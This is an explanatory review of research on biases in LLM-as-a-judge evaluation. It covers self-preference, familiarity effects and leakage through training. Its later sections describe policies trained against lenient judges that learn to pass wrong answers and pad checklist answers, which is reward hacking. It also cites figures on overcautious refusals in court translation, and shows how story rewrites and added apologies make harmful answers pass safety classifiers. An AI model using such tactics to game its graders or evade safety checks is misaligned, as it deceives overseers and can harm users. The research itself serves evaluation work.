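Some judges are biased against their own answers, sometimes strongly. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured self-preference in 20 models without human labels. Two benchmark judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave every answer to 100 prompts a score out of ten, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times. To allow for general tastes, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the model consistently picked a given answer in matched pairs written by other models.

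Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, 30.7 points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, 22.9 points below its baseline of 42.2%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three were near zero. One of those three, Llama 3.2 3B, had rates of 0.7% in both conditions because its choice almost always changed with the order of the answers, so its near-zero score is weak evidence of fairness.

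The method matches answers by quality only roughly. The two benchmark judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. Three experts who grouped the answers by quality agreed with the method on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. Some of the pairs treated as equal are therefore unequal, and a model whose answers were scored slightly too low will seem to favour itself.

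*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found an even wider range by comparing each judge's rating of its own answers with the average rating from the other judges. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than the others did, and GLM-4-flash rated its own 90% higher. On the researchers' own set of questions, the range was −21% to +56%. These percentages are hard to compare with the percentage points above because they are based on Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess with no natural zero. A gap of 100 points is 10% of a rating of 1,000 but 20% of a rating of 500.

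Whether judges favour or underrate their own writing can also depend on the task. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's. All 12 favoured their own captions after adjustment for each judge's severity and each writer's quality. Some judges do err in the same direction across studies. Llama 3.3 70B underrated its own answers by 3.2 points in PRIMEAPE and by 15.1 points in the test by Yang and colleagues.

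### Recognition and labels

One explanation for self-preference is that a judge recognises its own text and scores it higher for that reason. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. Without special training, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the others 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of 500 articles to recognise their own work raised their accuracy above 90%. Fine-tuned models that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more, in a roughly linear relationship.

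Panickssery and colleagues checked two other explanations for the link between self-recognition and self-preference. Training models to recognise their own writing might have improved their summaries, but judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training, so better writing does not explain the stronger preference. The fine-tuning itself might have caused the link, so they trained further models on unrelated properties such as length and the number of vowels. These models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference.

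Panickssery and colleagues accept that a correlation does not prove that models prefer their own writing because they recognise it. The control result also fits a common cause of both recognition and preference. Fine-tuning made the models more confident in choosing between two texts, and a more confident model will give more extreme answers both when asked which text is its own and when asked which is better.

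They also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled with their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other set or with Llama 2.

Chae and colleagues isolated the effect of labels by having models choose story elements instead of writing stories. Ten models from 2025 and 2026 each chose 20 elements from the same list of 200 one-sentence options, and repeated this 30 times. The judges scored the sets from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Because every model chose from the same sentences, no set had a model's prose style. The models' choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind a set 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

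When the judges did not know who had chosen a set, seven of the ten scored their own sets higher on average. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points above the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. After allowing for the quality of the sets and the severity of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to zero when Chae and colleagues left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score. Self-preference was also not significant in a separate model that kept all ten judges and allowed the effect to vary between them.

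Chae and colleagues then took sets that a judge had scored almost equally and told the judge either that a set was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, whoever had made the selection. All ten judges favoured the "own" label. Compared with no label, six raised scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered scores for sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the other label.

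The effect also appeared on 90 research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A model asked to review a draft it knows is its own will therefore probably inflate the scores. But most evaluations hide the author, and the experiment does not show that a judge recognises its own writing without a label.

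### Text the judge finds probable

A judge may also favour its own text without recognising it. A language model writes by choosing tokens it finds probable, so it gives its own answers higher probability than other models' answers. Researchers measure this with perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability a model gives each token. If that probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Low perplexity means the text is familiar to the model.

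Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with people's in each group. Five of the six models they could test chose the more familiar answer, the one with lower perplexity, more often, and in four of them this tendency was stronger than in people. For most of the judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the answers was their own, which suggests the judges responded to familiarity rather than authorship.

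The researchers could not run this test on GPT-4, which had the highest self-preference score, because OpenAI does not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Familiarity also does not always lead a judge to favour itself, because oasst-pythia-12b, one of the four models that reacted to perplexity more than people did, had a negative self-preference score.

Awuni and colleagues found supporting evidence in newer models. Judges were more familiar with answers from their own model family, giving each token a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for other families' answers. In a regression that controlled for quality, length and family, adding familiarity reduced the estimated effect of a shared family on a judge's support by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The remaining effect was still statistically significant. Awuni and colleagues do not interpret the 61% as the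 share of the effect caused by familiarity.

If judges prefer their own writing because it is familiar, both its style and its content could contribute. A model assigns high probability to phrases it often writes, such as "Here are some key points", and also to errors it has learned, such as a false date.

### Models trained on the judge's answers

A generator can pick up a judge's style by training on its answers, even if the two models have no common ancestor. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two small base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the trained copies against each other.

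The score measures how much two judges each favour their own student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40% and its own 60%. Each student averages 50% across the two judges. Each judge's figure for its own student is 20% above that average, so the score is 20%.

| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
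|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with large scores include Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no preference for their own students over each other's, perhaps because the two models already had similar preferences. The effect therefore depends on which judges developers compare, and two judges with the same bias would score zero.

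The score grew with the share of the training data that came from the judge, and it was largest for the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur throughout the data, such as format, which would make this form of self-preference largely a matter of style. They did not test that directly in this comparison. A judge from another model family offers less protection if the generator learned from that judge's answers, and developers often don't disclose their training data.

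### What a rewrite removes

If self-preference comes from style, rewriting both answers in the same style should remove it. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in an "attractive" or a humorous style, and excluded DeepSeek-V3 from the panel of judges that set the standard. They again measured bias as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives those answers.

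| Judge | New style | Bias before | Bias after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points | 30% |

The rewrite removed between 30% and 61% of the measured bias, but these figures are a poor estimate of how much self-preference comes from style. A rewrite can leave some of the original style in place, such as the order of the points, which would make the estimate too low. It can also improve a weak model's answers. If the panel then gave the small model more wins, a small judge that mostly guesses would score lower on bias even if style had no effect on its choices. Chen and colleagues checked whether the meaning had changed by comparing numerical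 representations of one model's answers before and after rewriting, and these largely overlapped. That check would probably not detect a corrected fact or an omitted step.

A judge can favour its own answers because it agrees with their content, and this preference would remain even if a rewrite removed every trace of the judge's style. A judge that treats 3.11 as larger than 3.8 will prefer an answer with the same mistake, however it is written. PRIMEAPE's figures suggest that self-preference extends beyond tone. Averaged over the twelve pairs, the estimate for truthfulness is +4.4 points, not far below the +5.7 for overall quality. But truthfulness scores can reflect style, since most judges in PRIMEAPE chose longer answers as more truthful more often than people did.

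In the story experiment, the judges saw no prose of their own, and self-preference largely disappeared even though the models' choices still differed. This is some evidence that style is the main cause. But the task had no right answers, so it could not show whether judges also prefer sets that share their factual mistakes. No experiment described here holds style fixed while varying whether the judge agrees with the content, so the relative effects of style and agreement remain unmeasured.

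## When wrong answers pass as correct

Shortcuts in length, tone and self-preference do the most harm when they raise the number of wrong answers that a judge accepts. A judge's pass rate, the share of answers it accepts, depends on its two error rates and on how often the generator is right:

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

The first product is the share of answers that are correct and accepted, and the second is the share that are flawed and accepted. Subtracting accuracy gives the judge–truth gap:

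gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

For the earlier batch of 100 answers, 40 of them correct, this gives 0.60 × 0.25 − 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.11. The gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy, because the false-positive rate is at most 1 and the false-negative rate is at least 0. Zhou derives this ceiling to predict which generators are exposed. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, for a judge that rejects 4% of correct answers and accepts either 65% or 91% of flawed ones. Zhou measured roughly this rise in acceptance after training.

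| Generator's accuracy | Ceiling on the gap | Gap at 65% false positives | Gap at 91% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 51.2 | 72.0 |
| 50% | 50 | 30.5 | 43.5 |
| 80% | 20 | 9.8 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.9 | 5.5 |

A judge can miss most errors and still show a small gap. In the bottom row, it accepts most flawed answers, but there are few of them. The gap is negative when the judge rejects more correct answers than it accepts flawed ones. Zhou found this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the generator was right 89% of the time and the pass rate was about 4 points lower.

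The gap is therefore large only when the generator often errs and the judge accepts most of its errors. A judge is probably more likely to accept them when it cannot reliably tell whether an answer is correct, when it relies instead on features that wrong answers can also have, and when training or selection has pushed the generator towards those features.

### Factual errors against brevity and bad grammar

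To see how graders weigh correctness against other features, Wu and Aji had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long and were either correct or contained planted errors of fact, spelling or grammar. Crowd workers, experts, GPT-4 and Claude-1 then compared the versions in pairs, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings. A version rated 110 points above another should win about 65% of their comparisons.

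| Version | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

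Both judges rated an answer with several minor errors above a correct answer half as long. They also rated answers with major errors above correct answers in poor English. One of the answers with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Crowd workers rated all the versions nearly the same, while experts rated the ungrammatical but correct answer well above those with factual errors.

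Every group of judges ranked the correct 100-word answer first, so they took accuracy into account. GPT-4's explanations show that it sometimes noticed the errors and still preferred the longer answer. The prompt asked for "level of detail" as well as accuracy, so some of the preference for length followed instructions. These judges are from 2023, and nobody had trained a generator against them.

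Newer judges can have a high false-positive rate without any such training. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 models reviewed feedback that the same 14 models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which puts their false-positive rate above 75%. If 90% of the feedback were valid, such a judge would accept about 94% of all the feedback, only 4 points more than the valid share. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also rejected 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other model.

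### Self-play against a judge with no answer key

Zhou tested what happens when a generator trains against such a judge. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, answered grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and graded its own answers without a reference answer. Training then made the accepted answers more likely relative to the rejected ones, a procedure known as self-play. To keep accuracy low, Zhou switched off the model's extended reasoning and required a short structured reply with a final answer and its working.

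On all 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between pass rate and accuracy grew from 51 points to 74, close to its maximum of 80. At least 78% of the answers the judge accepted after training were wrong. About two thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted 65% of the wrong answers.

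The same model wrote and graded the answers, so self-play might have made it a more lenient judge without changing the answers. Zhou checked this on a subset of 128 problems by having the original model grade wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had changed.

The choice of reward was also responsible for the gap between pass rate and accuracy. In a control experiment, Zhou kept the data and training method but rewarded answers that exactly matched the known solution. The gap changed by less than a point and accuracy rose by 3 points. With the judge's verdict as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy did not change.

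After training, judges that had played no part in it also accepted more of the wrong answers. The last two columns show the share of correct answers each judge accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted, so a judge that guessed would score 0.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | Correct minus wrong, before | Correct minus wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
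| Qwen3-4B (the generator itself) | 65% | 91% | 31 points | 6 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 38 points | 17 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 21 points | 5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 27 points | 8 points |

Llama's false-positive rate rose least, but it also accepted fewer correct answers than before, so it lost most of its ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Requiring several of these judges to agree did not solve the problem.

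The wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before. They were cleanly structured but contained an arithmetic mistake. The judges in this experiment therefore shared a weakness for plausible content. Correcting for length or formatting would not have addressed it, and favouring short answers might have made it worse.

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as generator and judge, and this time the answers grew longer. The pass rate rose in three of five runs, and in those three the share of replies that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. The share stayed lower in the other two runs, so length may have contributed to Gemma's higher pass rates.

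The generator's error rate made a large difference to the gap. When Zhou let Qwen3-4B reason step by step on a variant of the same problems, it was right about 84% of the time, and the gap after self-play was about 9 points out of a possible 16. Even so, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers. A harder benchmark did not by itself widen the gap. On competition mathematics with reasoning allowed, the model was right 64% of the time, and the gap before any training was also about 9 points.

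Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems on its own, so their difficulty does not explain why it failed as a judge. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 passed wrong answers to problems it could solve. Qwen3-4B's verdicts were limited to 256 tokens, which left little room for checking, but it used its ability to solve the problems when Zhou made it commit to its own answer first.

### Training on worked solutions

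Suppressing the generator's reasoning made Zhou's result easier to obtain, but few developers would do that on purpose. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, instead trained two policies that wrote out full solutions to GSM8K problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained by GRPO with no penalty for drift against a fixed judge that saw no reference answer. The table gives the larger policy's results on 200 held-out problems before and after 150 training steps.

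| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Answers the judge accepts | Judge–truth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% | 17 → 56 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% | 4 → 49 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% | 8 → 31 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 5 → 17 points |
| Known correct answers | 61% → 65% | no judge | no judge |

Training with two of the four judges made the policy much worse at arithmetic, even as those judges' approval of its answers rose above 90%. With the strongest judge, accuracy held steady, but the gap between approval and accuracy still tripled. Rewarding the policy according to known answers raised its accuracy by about 5 points in a separate test of 500 problems, so the training method could improve this policy when the reward was correct. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy made no measurable gain even with known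 answers, so its flat accuracy under the Qwen2.5-7B judge is weak evidence against that judge.

The Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted a wrong answer to a problem about three children drawing pictures. Randy drew 5, Peter drw 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. The layout is the same as in a correct solution. In the runs with the smallest judge, Qwen3-0.6B, the wrong answers that it accepted averaged 186 tokens and the others 183, which again rules out length as the main explanation.

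Judges that were better at telling correct from wrong answers before training were fooled less. Within a family, the larger judge did better, but judges of about the same size from different families varied widely. Of the wrong answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter policy that each judge would have rejected at first, Qwen2.5-7B came to accept the equivalent of 37%, Llama-3.1-8B 67% and OLMo-2-7B 85%. Wang's policies are very small by current standards, and the experiments covered one kind of problem.

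A lenient judge can also fail to teach a model when to decline to answer. Yue and Vance trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions or reply "I don't know". The model gave 11 wrong answers per 100 new questions after training with the answer key, and 18 after training with an open 9-billion-parameter judge at its default threshold. The judge accepted most of what the model wrote, including many wrong answers, so the model had little reason to decline.

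### Selecting the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection can also widen the gap between the share of answers a judge accepts and the share that are correct. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and grade them itself, then checked every program against hidden unit tests. With one program per problem, the judge accepted about 47% and 27% passed the tests, a gap of 20 points. When the judge picked the best of 16, it accepted 88% of the chosen programs and 29% passed, a gap of 59 points.

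A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, still had a gap of 38 points on the same programs. The gap also depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. On the same 1,920 candidate programs, Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of +72 points under a lenient prompt and −11 points under a strict one, where it accepted fewer of its chosen programs than were correct.

Those models were small, but *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) found the same problem with much stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs for four small Python tasks in 12 rounds of eight, and the two highest-scoring programs in each round were the starting point for the next. Half of the score came from tests used for selection, and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge. Gozel also ran hidden tests that never affected the selection.

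One task was to merge ranges of numbers that overlap or touch. The ranges (1, 2) and (2, 3) share an endpoint, so a correct program joins them into (1, 3). The winning program also joined (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch. None of the tests used for selection covered such a case. The judge described what the faulty line did and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs got a high score but failed the hidden tests.

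When Gozel asked Opus 4.8 to write this program itself, it succeeded in one of three attempts, and both failed attempts contained versions of the same misunderstanding. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all three. When Haiku judged this task, it gave a high score to only 4 of 96 programs that failed. On two other tasks, Sonnet 5 wrote correct programs from the first round, so no gap could appear.

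The last task, reading durations such as hours and minutes from text, fits the pattern less well. Neither judge ever solved it, and 37 and 41 failing programs got high scores, yet every program was correct by the final round of both runs. The experiment shows that selection can exploit a strong judge, but four tasks with two main runs each are too few to show how often this happens.

### Judges that share the generator's mistakes

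Opus 4.8 praised a mistake that it would probably have made itself. In 2025, two groups measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see whether two models choose the same wrong option.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

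similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probability each gives to every option. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies as these two would reach. If two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions and always certain of their choice, then by chance both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3%, so their expected agreement is 52%.

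Now suppose both models are right on 60% of questions and both wrong on 20%. If they pick the same wrong option on 18% of all questions, they agree on 78%, and their similarity is (0.78 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.54. If they pick the same wrong option on only a third of the questions they both miss, their similarity is 0.31. An older measure, which records only whether each model was right, would give the same score in both cases.

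Goel and colleagues used this measure to test whether judges favor models similar to themselves. They took 8,707 hard questions, measured similarity and accuracy on the multiple-choice version, and had the models answer again without the options. Nine judges then marked 39 models' free-text answers as correct or wrong without a reference. For every judge, the pass rate rose with similarity. Part of this increase is legitimate, because a capable judge should resemble other accurate models. Controlling for accuracy weakened the correlation, but it remained significant for all nine judges, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65.

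For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family that got 41% of the multiple-choice questions right. It accepted 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which got 51% right, so the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order. Both models are probably less accurate without the answer options, so the true gaps between acceptance rate and accuracy are probably larger than 30 and 16 points.

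These results do not separate shared mistakes from shared style. The similarity score does not measure style, but the judges read free-text answers, and models that make the same mistakes may also write alike. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation but did not establish a cause.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate averaged 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks.

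They then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Such a judge never reads an explanation, so style cannot influence it. Suppose that the judge is right on 80% of questions and picks the same wrong option as another model on 60% of the questions that both get wrong:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Both right | 55% | 78% |
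| Both wrong, same option (false positives) | 9% | 4.8% |
| Model right, judge wrong (false negatives) | 5% | 12% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 64% | 82.8% |

The judge overrates the weaker model by 4 points and underrates the stronger one by 7.2. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in the real data, where each judge tended to overrate the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and to underrate that of more accurate ones. Such a judge would make a small model look closer in accuracy to a large one than it is.

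Two models can choose the same wrong option without sharing training data, because a question may have one wrong option that looks right to almost anyone. Whatever the cause, the judge will accept the wrong answer.

Both groups found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On RewardBench pairs, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading judges from different companies, about the same as among Google's Gemini judges. Between a leading judge and a smaller open one, the correlation was 0.07. A judge from another company may therefore offer little protection against shared errors if both companies' models are among the strongest.

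### Checklists that reward mentioning things

When a policy's reward depends on how much of a checklist its answer meets, a wrong statement can earn reward in two ways. The judge may tick a criterion that the answer does not meet, or the checklist may have no criterion that covers the error.

To tell the two apart, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. Three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the criteria again, but their grades did not affect the training. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the policy had newly earned credit for were rejected by all three models.

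On medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Scores under the weaker judge rose from 0.21 to 0.29 and then slipped to 0.28, while scores under the stronger judge reached 0.32 and stayed there.

The judges' mistakes in crediting criteria had little to do with layout. The most common mistake, about a third of the total, was to credit an answer that contained only one of the two things a criterion asked for. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. The stronger judge made mistakes about a seventh as often, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. As with the arithmetic problems, the judges accepted content that resembled what they were looking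 for.

Using a stronger judge did not fix the problems with the checklist. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A policy can therefore get most of the reward by adding material. Over the medical run with the stronger judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

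The same three leading models then compared the trained policy with the starting model in two ways. With the checklist, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without it, and with a request to rate each answer's overall quality, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the checklist, from 1 to 7, show where the two disagree:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
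|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they made more claims of every kind. When the policy's answer to a question met more of the criteria that reward inclusion, the number of false claims tended to rise, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. The number still matters because acting on a single false statement about a medicine is no safer when the answer also contains many true ones.

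The ratings without the checklist are not neutral, because the judges' instructions push towards the starting model. The prompt told them to score a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one, and to mark down padding, which is reasonable for medical advice. The disagreement was also milder on HealthBench, whose criteria put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding errors and unwanted content. Excluding ties, the checklist favoured the trained policy on 68% of HealthBench questions, and the judges without it favoured the starting model on 57%.

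Part of the added length was boilerplate. Of all the criterion types, requests for a safety disclaimer had the largest gain, from 26% met to 60%. Without the checklist, the judges rated the trained policy's answers 5.61 for safety, slightly below the starting model's 5.76.

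## When harmful answers pass as safe

A safety judge decides whether an answer would help someone cause harm. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) ask their judge separately whether the answer contains content that meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society, and whether it declines the request. Deflecting the request or lecturing the user counts as declining. An answer can be harmless without refusing, for example by explaining why a plan is dangerous. It can contain a refusal and still be harmful if it also provides the requested content.

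A missed harm is a harmful answer that a judge calls safe, and a false alarm is a harmless answer that it calls unsafe. Safety papers usually call a missed harm a false negative because they treat harm as the thing to detect. Earlier sections called the equivalent mistake, passing a wrong answer as correct, a false positive.

When a live filter misses a harmful answer, that answer reaches the user. In a benchmark, the same mistake makes the generator look safer than it is. A false alarm withholds something the user could legitimately have had. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that overly cautious models refused 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries in criminal-court work, where the material is often disturbing and someone still has to translate it.

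Suppose a judge estimates the probability p that an answer is harmful. Blocking the answer costs (1 − p) × F on average, where F is the cost of a false alarm, and letting it through costs p × M, where M is the cost of a missed harm. Blocking is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a harmful answer is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, the judge should block any answer with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. A reassuring phrase that lowers the judge's estimate from 15% to 5% would then let the answer through. A judge that blocks only above 50% would let the answer through with or without the phrase.

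Users will notice false alarms more than missed harms. If 10 of 1,000 answers are harmful, a judge that misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones lets one harmful answer through and blocks about 50 harmless ones. Users may complain about the blocked answers, but the missed harm can go unrecorded.

### Stories, news reports and lists

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether the style of a harmful answer affects its chance of passing as safe. They took 100 answers that people had already labelled, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a list, as formal news and as a story. New human labels matched the original ones for 100% of the lists, 99% of the news versions and 100% of the stories. Four open judges then labelled every version.

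| Judge | Harms missed: original | List | News | Story | False alarms: original | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The story style raised the share of harmful answers judged safe by 24 percentage points for the HarmBench classifier, 20 for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard. (The paper's text gives WildGuard's rise as 12 points, but 12% is its rate after the rewrite.) These judges also flagged fewer safe answers as harmful when they were written as stories, so the style made them more likely to call any answer safe. Llama Guard became slightly stricter.

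With only 50 harmful answers, each one counts for two points, so WildGuard's change is five answers and the HarmBench classifier's is twelve. Lists raised every judge's accuracy by one or two verdicts in 100, which could easily be chance. These results show no sign that list formatting, which many quality judges overrate, helps harmful answers pass.

In a September 2026 test of eight judges, Zhou, Ye and colleagues found that altering tone alone changed about 2% of correct verdicts from the two most susceptible language-model judges and at most 0.6% from the others. Susceptibility to other alterations differed sharply between judges.

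### Apologies and comparisons

Judges can also compare two answers and pick the safer one, and developers use these comparisons to decide which model is safer overall. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from five model families this way. Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts on five kinds of harm, including misinformation and self-harm, and three people labelled each of 2,303 pairs of answers.

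In one test, the judge compared an answer with either a copy that had an apology added at the start or a longer rewrite with the same meaning. The fair verdict is a tie. In the other, more realistic test, the judge compared answers from two models before and after the researchers altered all the answers from one of them. The first two columns of figures below show how often the judge chose the altered version minus how often it chose the original. The last two show how much the win rate of the model with altered answers changed, in percentage points.

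| Judge | Apology, same answer | Longer wording, same answer | Apology, two models | Longer wording, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | −25 | +15 | −1 |
| GPT-4o | +83 | −14 | +13 | −1 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | −9 | +12 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | −12 | +10 | −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | −5 | +4 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +8 | +6 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +1 | +12 | 0 |
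| Mistral Large | +39 | −5 | +1 | −1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | −22 | +5 | −2 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | +8 | −8 | −1 |

Nine of the 11 judges strongly preferred the apologetic copy. The paper's headline figure of a 98% shift comes from this test, in which the answers differed only in the apology. When the answers came from two models, the largest shift was 15 points. That is still far more than noise, because repeating the same comparisons changed a model's win rate by less than one point.

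Longer wording had almost no effect when judges compared answers from two models, and most judges marked it down when the answers were otherwise the same. This seems to conflict with PRIMEAPE, where all twelve judges chose the longer answer as safer more often than people did. The PRIMEAPE answers differed in content as well as length, so the judges may have been responding to something long answers tend to contain, such as warnings.

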